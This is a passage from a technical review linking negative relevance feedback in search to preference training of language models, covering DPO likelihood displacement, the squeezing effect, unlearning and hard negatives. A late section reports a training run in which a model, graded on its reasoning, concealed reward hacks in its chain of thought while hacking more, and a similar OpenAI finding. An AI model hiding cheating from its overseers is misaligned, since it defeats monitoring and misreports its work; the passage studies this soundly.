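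Using separate negative models did not improve the vector-space model's results on the web pages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the high weights that the vector-space model gives rare words. In a vector built from a single page, these words can outweigh the ones that describe the topic. For one page about mining, the heaviest term was the meaningless string "xxxxx", whereas the language model ranked "mine" first. Averaging ten pages reduces the weight of such stray terms, so the best way to handle varied negatives depends partly on how noisy each one is.

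An earlier study of the same problem, Wang, Fang and Zhai's *Improve Retrieval Accuracy for Difficult Queries using Negative Feedback* (2007), found no clear advantage for separate negative models over a single one. On 51 hard queries, a single model raised MAP from 0.0405 to 0.0470, and separate models raised it to 0.0462. On a smaller set of 26 queries, the separate models did better. The researchers also tried deleting the query's own words from the negative model, since bad results contain them too. This made almost no difference to MAP on the 51 queries and lowered it from 0.0353 to 0.0329 on the 26, mainly because of one query. Since one query can have this much effect, the small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

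The similarity test and the larger sets of artificially hard queries give stronger evidence for separate models. On those larger sets, separate negative models again did better with the language model, though by small margins.

### Penalising only close matches

A negative model is reliable only for documents that closely resemble it. If the system subtracts each document's similarity to the model from the document's score, it also favors documents that are unlike the bad results. Most documents in a collection are unlike those results, but that doesn't make them more relevant.

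Wang and colleagues therefore penalised only the documents most similar to known bad results, and compared two ways of choosing them. The first method penalised a fixed number of the 1,000 documents being reranked. Its results were very sensitive to that number, probably because a fixed quota penalises some documents even when none closely resembles a known bad result. The second method ranked the entire collection by similarity to the bad results, and penalised any of the 1,000 documents that appeared near the top of that list. The number of penalised documents then varied from query to query, and the results were more stable. They still got worse when the researchers extended the list far enough to include documents that were not much like the bad results.

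With these restrictions, MAP rose as the researchers increased the number of non-relevant documents, each with its own model, from none to ten.

### Queries that cannot hold negative evidence

In the vector-space model, deleting negative weights can make even a perfectly chosen negative example useless, because the query has no other way to record it. In the first example, the one-word query "jaguar" was (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the car review (0.8, 0, 0.6) at full weight gives (0.2, 0, −0.6). The wildlife article then scores 0.12 and the car review −0.20, so the order is right. If the system replaces the negative weight with 0, the query becomes (0.2, 0, 0), which is the original query scaled down and ranks every document as before.

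The language-model approach has a more basic obstacle, which is that a probability cannot be negative. A query model normally keeps only its most important words and gives all the others a probability of 0. If the user wants to avoid "engine", the system can only lower that word's probability to 0, the same value it gives thousands of words the user has expressed no opinion about. The system can therefore ignore "engine", but it cannot count the word against a document. A very small positive probability would be worse, because it would favour "engine" over all those other words.

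In their 2007 paper, Wang and colleagues got round this by leaving the query model alone and keeping the negative evidence in a model of its own. The score of a document d is:

score = −D(Q ‖ d) + β × D(N ‖ d)

Q is the query model, N is the negative model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that also appears in the RLHF penalty. A document scores well if its word probabilities are close to the query's and far from those of the bad results. Apart from terms that are the same for every document, the score equals the sum over all words w of:

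( P(w | Q) − β × P(w | N) ) × log P(w | d)

The term in brackets is Rocchio's subtraction again. It can be negative because it is a weight in the scoring formula, not a probability. The gain over the original ranking came from having a way to use the negative evidence. Ordinary feedback wrongly treated the top results as relevant, and it lowered MAP on both sets of hard queries.

### Feedback that contradicts the ranking

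Dunlop (1997), in *The Effect of Accessing Nonmatching Documents on Relevance Feedback*, looked at feedback on documents that do not match the query, which a user might reach by following links. This suggests testing any feedback method by whether judgements have the largest effect when they contradict the ranking. If a user marks a poorly matching document as relevant, or a closely matching one as non-relevant, the system has made a mistake that it should correct, whereas rejecting a document already ranked last should change little.

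According to Tripathi, Medlar and Głowacka (2019), in *How Relevance Feedback is Framed Affects User Experience, but not Behaviour*, Dunlop showed that negative feedback often doesn't behave as one would logically expect. For example, this can happen with Rocchio's rule when the system ranks by cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors) and keeps negative weights. The table shows how one judgement changes the query's similarity to the judged document in such a system, with the customary weights of 0.75 and 0.15.

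| Judged document | Similarity before | After a "relevant" mark | After a "non-relevant" mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| No match | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

Positive feedback passes the test, since the surprising mark, on the document that did not match, moves the similarity by 0.60, while the unsurprising one moves it by 0.13. Negative feedback fails, since rejecting the close match moves the similarity by only 0.07, less than the 0.15 from rejecting a document that never matched. For small weights, the change is roughly proportional to 1 − c², where c is the similarity before feedback, so either kind of mark has less effect the better the document matched. That is sensible for relevant marks but backwards for non-relevant ones. With a plain dot product, Rocchio's rule fails less badly, because a negative mark lowers the scores of all documents of equal length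 by the same amount, however well they matched.

Deleting negative weights removes the anomaly for a document that shares no words with the query, because rejecting that document no longer changes anything. But this works by discarding all the negative evidence, including evidence that would be useful.

These failures are faults of the methods, so they don't show how much a better method could learn from non-relevant examples. Tripathi and colleagues argue that negative feedback should be more informative than positive feedback. If the query is roughly right, most highly ranked documents should be relevant, so rejecting one gives the system more information than approving one. This depends on the quality of the search. On the hard queries that Wang and colleagues studied, nearly all the top documents were bad, so another rejection was expected and added little information.

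### Unjudged documents counted as non-relevant

The probabilistic method of Robertson and Sparck Jones needs to know how often each term occurs in non-relevant documents. Users judge too few documents to show this, so the standard solution is to treat every document not known to be relevant as non-relevant. In the version that Salton and Buckley give, the estimate for a term is:

(documents containing the term − relevant documents containing it) / (all documents − relevant documents)

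Marking a document non-relevant changes none of these numbers, so the formula treats a document that the user has read and rejected exactly like one that nobody has opened. It fails Dunlop's test completely, because rejecting the top result has no effect.

However, the assumption describes the collection accurately. Only a few of its millions of documents are relevant to any one query, so counting every document as non-relevant hardly changes the word frequencies. In *Incorporating Non-Relevance Information in the Estimation of Query Models*, Meij, Weerkamp and colleagues (2008) tested whether real rejections work better than the whole collection. Their method favours words that are more likely in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. They estimated word frequencies in non-relevant documents from documents that judges had rejected in one version, and from the whole collection in the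 other.

With three relevant and three non-relevant examples per query, the whole collection did slightly better than the rejected documents, with an estimated MAP of 0.2787 against 0.2750. With the largest set of judgements, the rejected documents scored higher, 0.2822 to 0.2810, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a subset of 31 queries, the whole collection did better at every level of feedback. Meij and colleagues attribute this to the variety of non-relevant documents, which the whole collection represents better than a few rejected examples can.

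Tripathi and colleagues point out that systems often treat any unmarked result as non-relevant, even though the user may not have seen it. This assumption is much less safe near the top of a ranking than further down, because relevant documents are concentrated there. In a later experiment by Ma and Lin, the top 20 results contained three to five relevant documents on average. A user who marked only one would leave two to four in the negative set, and the system would then push the query away from what the user wanted.

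### Later checks

Meij and colleagues did their work for the relevance feedback track at TREC 2008, which gave every research group the same judgements to learn from, ranging from none to dozens per query. The organisers, Buckley and Robertson, observed in *Relevance Feedback Track Overview* (2008) that feedback algorithms had changed little in 30 years, partly because researchers had no common way to compare them.

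The track did little to show that negative feedback helps. Another Amsterdam group, Kaptein, Kamps and Hiemstra, tried different amounts of feedback with and without non-relevant documents, and their best method used only relevant documents. Lv and Zhai, from the University of Illinois, trained a model to predict, for each query, how much weight to give the feedback relative to the original query. This was more effective and more robust than using a fixed weight.

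Combining negative feedback with positive feedback has worked better when the method models the two separately. Ma and Lin (2014), in *A Multiple Relevance Feedback Strategy with Positive and Negative Models*, simulated a user who looks through the top 20 results. They built one positive model from the relevant documents and a negative model from each non-relevant one. They removed the words most typical of the relevant documents from the negative models, so that the system would not penalise the topic itself. The table shows MAP for the results after the first 20, with 30 words taken from the relevant documents.

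| Feedback used | News articles (112 queries) | Web pages (129 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.272 |
| Non-relevant documents only | 0.229 | 0.276 |
| Relevant documents only | 0.260 | 0.282 |
| Both | 0.266 | 0.286 |

Non-relevant documents helped on both collections, with or without relevant ones. But once the system had the relevant documents, the non-relevant ones added only 0.006 on one collection and 0.004 on the other. On the news articles, relevant documents alone had added 0.040.

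Other researchers have found it useful to select which non-relevant documents to use, for instance only those close to the query. It may even help to add a non-relevant document to the query instead of subtracting it. An article about leopards is non-relevant to a search for jaguars, but it may well contain "forest", "prey" and "habitat", which would help to find relevant documents. *The Healing Power of Poison* (Dehghani, Abnar and Kamps, 2016) is about such helpful non-relevant documents. Rocchio's rule cannot use them because it subtracts every word in a non-relevant document, including those that also appear in relevant ones.

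## What goes wrong when a model learns from rejected answers?

Training against rejected answers can make the chosen answers less likely as well, and the lost probability can go to answers worse than either. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers. Lowering the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write also concentrates probability on the text it was already most likely to write. But in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, training on rejected answers alone has improved some models.

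### How the chosen answer loses probability

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answer is "No", the rejected answer is "Never", and the only other word in the vocabulary is "Yes". Each word has a vector with two coordinates, which represent how negative the word is and how natural it is as a reply. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The prompt's hidden vector is (1, 4), so the words score 6, 3 and 2, and softmax gives "No" a probability of about 94%.

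For one-token answers, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, here (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). Both words are negative, but Never, the rejected one, is more negative. Subtracting it therefore cancels the meaning they share and leaves a vector that points away from negation, towards Yes. As long as the token vectors don't change, every step has this direction, and more training moves the hidden vector further along it.

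| Multiple of (−1, 1) added | Gap between No and Never | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 93.7% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 11.9% | <0.1% | 88.0% |

The gap grows in every row, so the DPO loss keeps falling and the training appears to work. The probability of "No" rises very slightly at first, because "Never" loses a little more probability than "Yes" gains. It then falls heavily, and by the last row the model nearly always answers "Yes", the opposite of the answer the judge chose.

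### One prompt and one token

Several research groups had noticed that the probability of chosen answers can fall before Razin and colleagues gave the first systematic account. Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, long answers, and the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary for the probability to fall. They briefly trained three models to give the chosen one-word answer to prompts asking whether they agree with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

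| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
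| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In these experiments, it was catastrophic when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Models without the initial supervised training gave similar results.

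Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, a large dot product between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors pushes the chosen answer's probability down. They prove that likely tokens also push it down if their vectors point along the difference between those two vectors, as the vector for Yes does in the worked example.

### Safety training that made models less safe

The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model picked the better one.

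DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This happened even though no pair taught the models to prefer complying over refusing. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal over a very similar one, much like No and Never. Both refusals became less likely, and some of the probability they lost went to answers that complied.

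DPO has often improved how well models follow ordinary instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, probability lost by one can easily shift to another. Refusals are different because most other answers to an unsafe request are worse.

### Finding the harmful pairs

For full-length answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors for the chosen answer to get a total C, and those for the rejected answer to get a total R. Their measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is:

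CHES = C · R − C · C

The score is high when R points in the same direction as C and is at least as long. If C is (3, 1), a rejected answer with the total (4, 1) gives 13 − 10 = 3, while one with the total (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10, so the first pair is more dangerous.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each set. The chosen answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets, as intended, but the higher the score, the more probability they lost, without exception. Two simpler measures did not predict the losses: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the dot product of the two answers' last hidden vectors.

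However, a long rejected answer raises the score simply by being long. Hidden vectors for different answers nearly always have positive dot products, so a longer answer adds more positive terms. Filtering by the raw score would tend to keep pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one, which could teach the model to be wordy. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a version of the score that corrects for length.

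### Filtering or a supervised term

In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The filter therefore has to discard most of the data, at least when most pairs contain two refusals.

The main alternative keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer:

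loss = DPO loss − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

Here λ sets the strength of the added term. In the worked example, this term pulls the hidden vector towards No's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all three token vectors. At the start, No has 94% of the probability, so the average is almost equal to No's vector and the pull is only (0.02, 0.05). When No has fallen to 50%, the pull is (1.99, 0.00), which points directly away from Yes. The term therefore has little effect until the chosen answer loses probability. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model.

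Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term also prevented the fall in refusals, but that filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering did better partly because of the task. Most of the pairs left after filtering contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, which is the distinction the researchers wanted the model to learn. A model learns little about refusing from a pair of refusals, whatever the loss. Discarding similar pairs could do much more harm on a dataset where the small differences matter, such as one that pairs a proof with the same proof containing one wrong line.

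### A smaller weight for the rejected answer

Search engines usually give non-relevant examples a fraction of the weight of relevant ones. Giving the rejected answer less weight than the chosen one also prevents displacement in the worked example. The table shows the result of adding the vector for "No" and subtracting some fraction of the vector for "Never".

| Weight on Never | New hidden vector | No | Never | Yes |
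|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 4) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | (0, 5) | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 5) | 96.8% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | (2.4, 5) | 93.1% | 6.9% | <0.1% |

With a weight of 0.2, the ratio that Cummins recommends for search, No stays at 93% and Yes almost disappears. But Never rises from 4.7% to 6.9%, and its gap from No shrinks from 3 to 2.6, so training has slightly weakened the judgement it was meant to teach. This happens because No's vector has a large dot product with Never's, so moving towards No without subtracting enough raises Never even more than No. A weight of 0.5 works better than either extreme. The best value depends on the vectors, so the usual weights from search can't simply be reused for language models.

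Both fields have partly the same reason to give rejected examples a small weight. Subtracting a bad search result at full weight removes much of the query, just as subtracting "Never" removes much of what makes "No" the right answer. A small weight also makes sense in search because non-relevant documents vary so much, but this reason doesn't apply to an example with one rejected word.

Experiments with DPO suggest that good examples matter more than bad ones, which is close to what search researchers found. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept the chosen answers fixed while varying the quality of the rejected ones, and performance changed little. When they kept the rejected answers fixed and improved the chosen ones, performance rose consistently.

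Several newer methods treat chosen and rejected answers unequally. *ACPO* (2026) puts different constraints on each in models that handle both images and text. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften the push against the rejected answer.

### What later research has changed

Research since 2024 has confirmed that displacement is common and clarified when it happens. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters during DPO. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell throughout, while the log-probability of the chosen answers rose slowly and then fell. The worked example shows the same pattern, with a tiny gain for No before the large loss.

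This pattern also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. Problems appeared when many related pairs influenced each other, which the paper offers as a possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with just one pair, but they trained for many steps. A pair that is harmless for one step can still cause harm after many. Razin and colleagues also show mathematically that additional pairs can make displacement worse, so the two explanations are compatible.

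A different line of argument holds that some decline is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes earlier work that starts from the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Suppose supervised training has already made the reference model produce each answer as often as it appears among the chosen ones. Then:

average of log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) = −(divergence of the reference model from the trained model)

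A divergence is never negative, so the average starts at 0 and any change to the model lowers it. A modest fall in the average is therefore unsurprising after supervised training on the chosen answers. This doesn't explain why training a model to prefer No would make Yes more likely, or why displacement also occurs without the supervised stage.

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer could never appear in a comparison. The result requires each answer's probability to change independently, but in a real network the answers share weights. In the experiments on "No" and "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply, although it was neither the chosen nor the rejected answer.

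Researchers have not settled on a fix for displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero, and looks for alternatives to the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty that resist it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue.

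### The squeezing effect

In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described another way chosen answers can lose probability, which they called the squeezing effect. It comes from softmax and doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of one token by adjusting the scores directly, with step size η. If the token's probability is p, its score falls by η × (1 − p). Every other token's score rises by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The table shows one step with η = 1 for a vocabulary of four tokens.

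| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| B | 25% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| C | 14% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting D frees less than one percentage point of probability, because the model would hardly ever have written it. Yet A gains nine points, nearly all of them from B and C, which nobody rejected. If the judges wanted B, the model is now less likely to write it. Rejecting A instead makes every other token more likely.

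DPO avoids this effect when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, because raising one and lowering the other have effects on other tokens that cancel out. After the answers diverge, these effects no longer cancel. Lowering the probability of each rejected token then squeezes the probabilities at that position, and can also affect the chosen answer through the shared weights.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), uses the effect to explain why chosen answers become less likely late in DPO. By then the rejected answers are very unlikely, which is when the effect is strongest. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that handle images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model. DPO's factor s often doesn't shrink the update for these answers enough.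 It starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the rejected answer was improbable from the beginning. This is the reverse of Dunlop's criterion for search, under which rejecting something already ranked last should change little.

The squeezing effect and likelihood displacement can both lower the chosen answer's probability, but they have different causes, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing. The squeezing effect favours the token that is already most likely. In the worked example, No was the most likely token, but it lost to Yes, the least likely of the three, because of the direction of their vectors. Fixing one cause may therefore leave the other in place.

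The 2026 paper analyzes the push against rejected answers and finds that errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes using sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that steers training away from sharply curved regions by computing each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher.

### Training only on bad text

Developers sometimes have only bad examples. In unlearning, for instance, they want a model to forget private data or copyrighted text. The obvious method is to reverse ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of the unwanted text at every step.

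Training only to make rejected answers less likely soon ruins the model. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling forever. The push doesn't weaken either, because it scales with 1 − p, which approaches its maximum of 1 as the text becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps changing weights that the model needs for everything else, long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and its answers can turn into gibberish. Negative-only Rocchio feedback could also make search results worse, but only for the current query.

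Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). They take the DPO loss and leave out the chosen answer. For an unwanted text y, apart from a constant factor, that gives:

loss = −log σ( −β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

This loss can't fall below 0, and the push against the text is now multiplied by σ( β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ). This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With β at 0.1, it drops below 0.05 when the text has become about six trillion times less likely. A text of 100 tokens reaches that point once each token has lost about a quarter of its probability.

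Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this method approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than plain reversal does. On a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, versions of the method gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of its fine-tuning data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. The loss still doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the best versions also trained the model on text it was supposed to remember.

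### When rejections alone are enough

Despite these failures, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training on wrong answers alone can work about as well as standard reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and a program marked each one right or wrong. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The researchers compared both with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use all the solutions.

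Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@k at high k shows whether the model can still find different routes to an answer. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% at Pass@1 after training on wrong solutions only, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. At Pass@64, the scores were 98.0% and 98.2%. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve this model. It raised the other model's Pass@1, but for k above 8 that model scored lower than it had before training, because its answers had become concentrated on a few solutions that were already likely.

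Zhu and colleagues then combined the signals from correct and wrong solutions, giving more weight to the wrong ones. Search systems usually do the opposite. Their approach performed better overall than the standard methods.

The main difference from DPO's failures is that here the model has just written the wrong answers itself, so they tend to be answers to which it assigns high probability, like token A in the table above. Lowering their probability spreads it over the alternatives. Once a wrong answer becomes rare, it seldom appears among the new samples, so training stops lowering its probability. A fixed set of DPO pairs lacks this limit, because the same rejected answer appears on every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become.

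The labels are also more reliable than those in preference pairs, because a solution marked wrong nearly always has the wrong final answer. A rejected answer in a preference pair may be acceptable, like the rejected refusals in the safety experiment, and lowering its probability then makes the model less likely to give a good answer.

Finally, rejections can only redistribute probability among answers the model can already produce, so they help only if some of those answers are good. The 4-billion-parameter model was an especially favourable case. It already scored 94.5% before this training when using its "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode turned off, so the training mostly had to bring out an ability the model already had. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that the other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B,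 improved greatly at mathematics even when its rewards were random, while models from other families generally did not. Results from these two models may therefore overstate how much negative examples help other models. Negative feedback in search had a similar limit on the hardest queries, where most of the remaining results were bad too.

Negative examples may also have some value in ordinary DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of the two halves of the DPO update separately. Early in training, the negative half worked against the model's eventual direction. Later it helped shape the model's behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be partly why DPO generalises better than supervised training.

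### Penalising what a model admits

A penalty can also backfire even when it reduces exactly the text it targets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the grader had access to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. This pressured the model not to write openly about reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

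During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, and mentioned ones fell by about a tenth.

This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar result in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and went on cheating.

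The outcome resembles likelihood displacement, since training lowered the probability of one kind of text and something worse took its place. But it can be explained without similar vectors or the squeezing effect. If the grader has access to the reasoning, a solution that uses a shortcut and mentions it is likely to lose reward, while one that uses the same shortcut without mentioning it can keep the reward. Training therefore favours leaving the shortcut unmentioned. Hiding the reasoning from the grader would remove this incentive, whereas filtering out similar pairs or giving the penalty less weight would not. Hiding the reasoning would also keep it useful for detecting when a model cheats.

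## Which rejected examples teach the most?

The most useful rejected examples are plausible mistakes, which the system ranks highly or produces often but which are clearly worse than the chosen examples. Search researchers established this first. They also found that the main danger is treating a good document as rejected, because the higher a system ranks an unlabelled document, the more likely it is to be good. With language models, the quality of the chosen answers usually matters more than the choice of rejected ones, and a rejected answer can be so close to the chosen one that the model learns nothing from it.

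### Query zones

In a routing task, the system builds a lasting profile from the many articles a user has already marked, then uses it to pick out new articles as they arrive. The usual method applied Rocchio's rule and treated every article not known to be relevant as non-relevant. Singhal, Mitra and Buckley (1997), in *Learning Routing Queries in a Query Zone*, argued that most of those articles are too far from the topic to be useful.

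One of their examples is a search for a disk drive for a Mac. Rocchio's rule gives "computer" a high weight because most relevant articles contain the word and most of the collection does not. But the hard part is separating articles about Mac drives from other articles about computers, and "computer" helps little with that. The same thing happened with a real query about the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The word "soviet" had an average weight of 2.97 in relevant articles and 0.16 in all the non-relevant ones, a difference of 2.81. Its average was 2.50 in the non-relevant articles among the 5,000 closest to the query, so subtracting that instead left only 0.47.

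Singhal and colleagues called this neighbourhood a query zone and learned only from the non-relevant articles inside it. They tested this on two sets of 50 TREC queries, scoring each profile on articles not used to train it. When they chose each query's zone size using results on the training articles, average precision rose from 0.396 to 0.444 on one set (12%) and from 0.355 to 0.387 on the other (9%). This is compatible with Meij and colleagues' finding that the whole collection did about as well as a few rejected documents, since a zone contains thousands.

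The zones also lowered the best weight for the non-relevant average from about four times that of the relevant average to roughly the same. Both weights are far above the one fifth that Cummins suggests. This is probably because an average over a huge number of unrelated articles is close to 0 for almost every word, so subtracting it does little unless γ is large. A value of γ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which documents it applies to.

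A zone can also be too small. Using the 1,000 closest articles for every query raised average precision by 10% on the first set but lowered it by 9% on the second. About a third of the second set's test documents came from newsgroups and other sources unlike the training articles, and the profiles had been fitted to too narrow a range of mistakes.

### Hard negatives in neural search

Many neural search engines turn the question and each passage into vectors and rank the passages by dot product. Training raises the score of a relevant passage and lowers the scores of others, called negatives. A collection may hold millions of passages, so each training step can use only a small sample of them.

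Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, showed why a model learns so little from random negatives, which are irrelevant passages picked at random. With the logistic loss that reward models use, the size of a training step is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the relevant passage's score minus the negative's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.00005 when the relevant passage leads by 10. The model soon scores a random passage about whales far below a relevant one about disk drives, which leaves almost nothing to correct. None of the random negatives the researchers checked were among the 100 wrong passages that the model scored highest.

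Their method, ANCE, instead draws one negative for each relevant passage from the model's top 200 results. It recomputes the vectors for the whole collection every 10,000 training batches, so that the negatives come from a recent version of the model. Negatives that the current system scores highly are called hard negatives.

Xiong and colleagues tested ANCE on MS MARCO, a set of questions from the Bing search engine. They scored each question as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contained none, and averaged the scores to get the mean reciprocal rank. Models first trained on negatives from keyword search reached 0.280 after further training on random negatives and 0.330 after further training with ANCE. In tests on a commercial search engine, ANCE improved retrieval by 14% to 18%.

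### Good passages trained as bad ones

Hard negatives help only if they are actually irrelevant to the question. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, but its annotators marked an average of only 1.1 per question as relevant. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined unmarked passages among the top results for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. These passages are false negatives, and training on them as negatives teaches the system to rank good passages lower. For example, the second-ranked passage for a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz was unmarked, even though it explained that kilo means a thousand and mega a million.

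The table shows the effect on mean reciprocal rank.

| Negatives used in training | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other questions | 0.333 |
| Top results, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| Top results, filtered | 0.364 |

The filter was a cross-encoder, a slower network that processes the question and passage together instead of turning each into a separate vector. Qu and colleagues kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. For the kilohertz question, this left a passage at rank 14 about measuring processor speeds in megahertz and gigahertz, which shares words with the question but does not answer it.

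ANCE did well on the same dataset without a filter, which the number and depth of its samples may partly explain. Qu and colleagues used four hard negatives for each relevant passage, whereas ANCE used one from anywhere in the top 200, where most passages are probably wrong. Another precaution is to avoid the hardest negatives. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples passages ranked near the relevant one but only moderately similar to the question. Such passages were more informative and less likely to be false negatives.

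### Language models as search engines

Jin and colleagues applied these ideas to preference fine-tuning. They compared the language model to a fast retriever whose collection contains every possible answer, and the reward model to a cross-encoder, because it processes the prompt and answer together. Training a language model on a reward model's judgements then resembles using a slow, accurate search network to teach a fast one.

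They also point out that a retriever can train against only a sample of its collection, while a language model in supervised training compares the correct next token with its entire vocabulary. The language model therefore starts preference fine-tuning better trained than a typical retriever.

To test whether harder negatives help, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Mathstral, with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was always correct. They compared four kinds of rejected answer, from easiest to hardest:

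- an answer to an unrelated prompt from another dataset
- a solution to a different mathematics problem
- a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1
- a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

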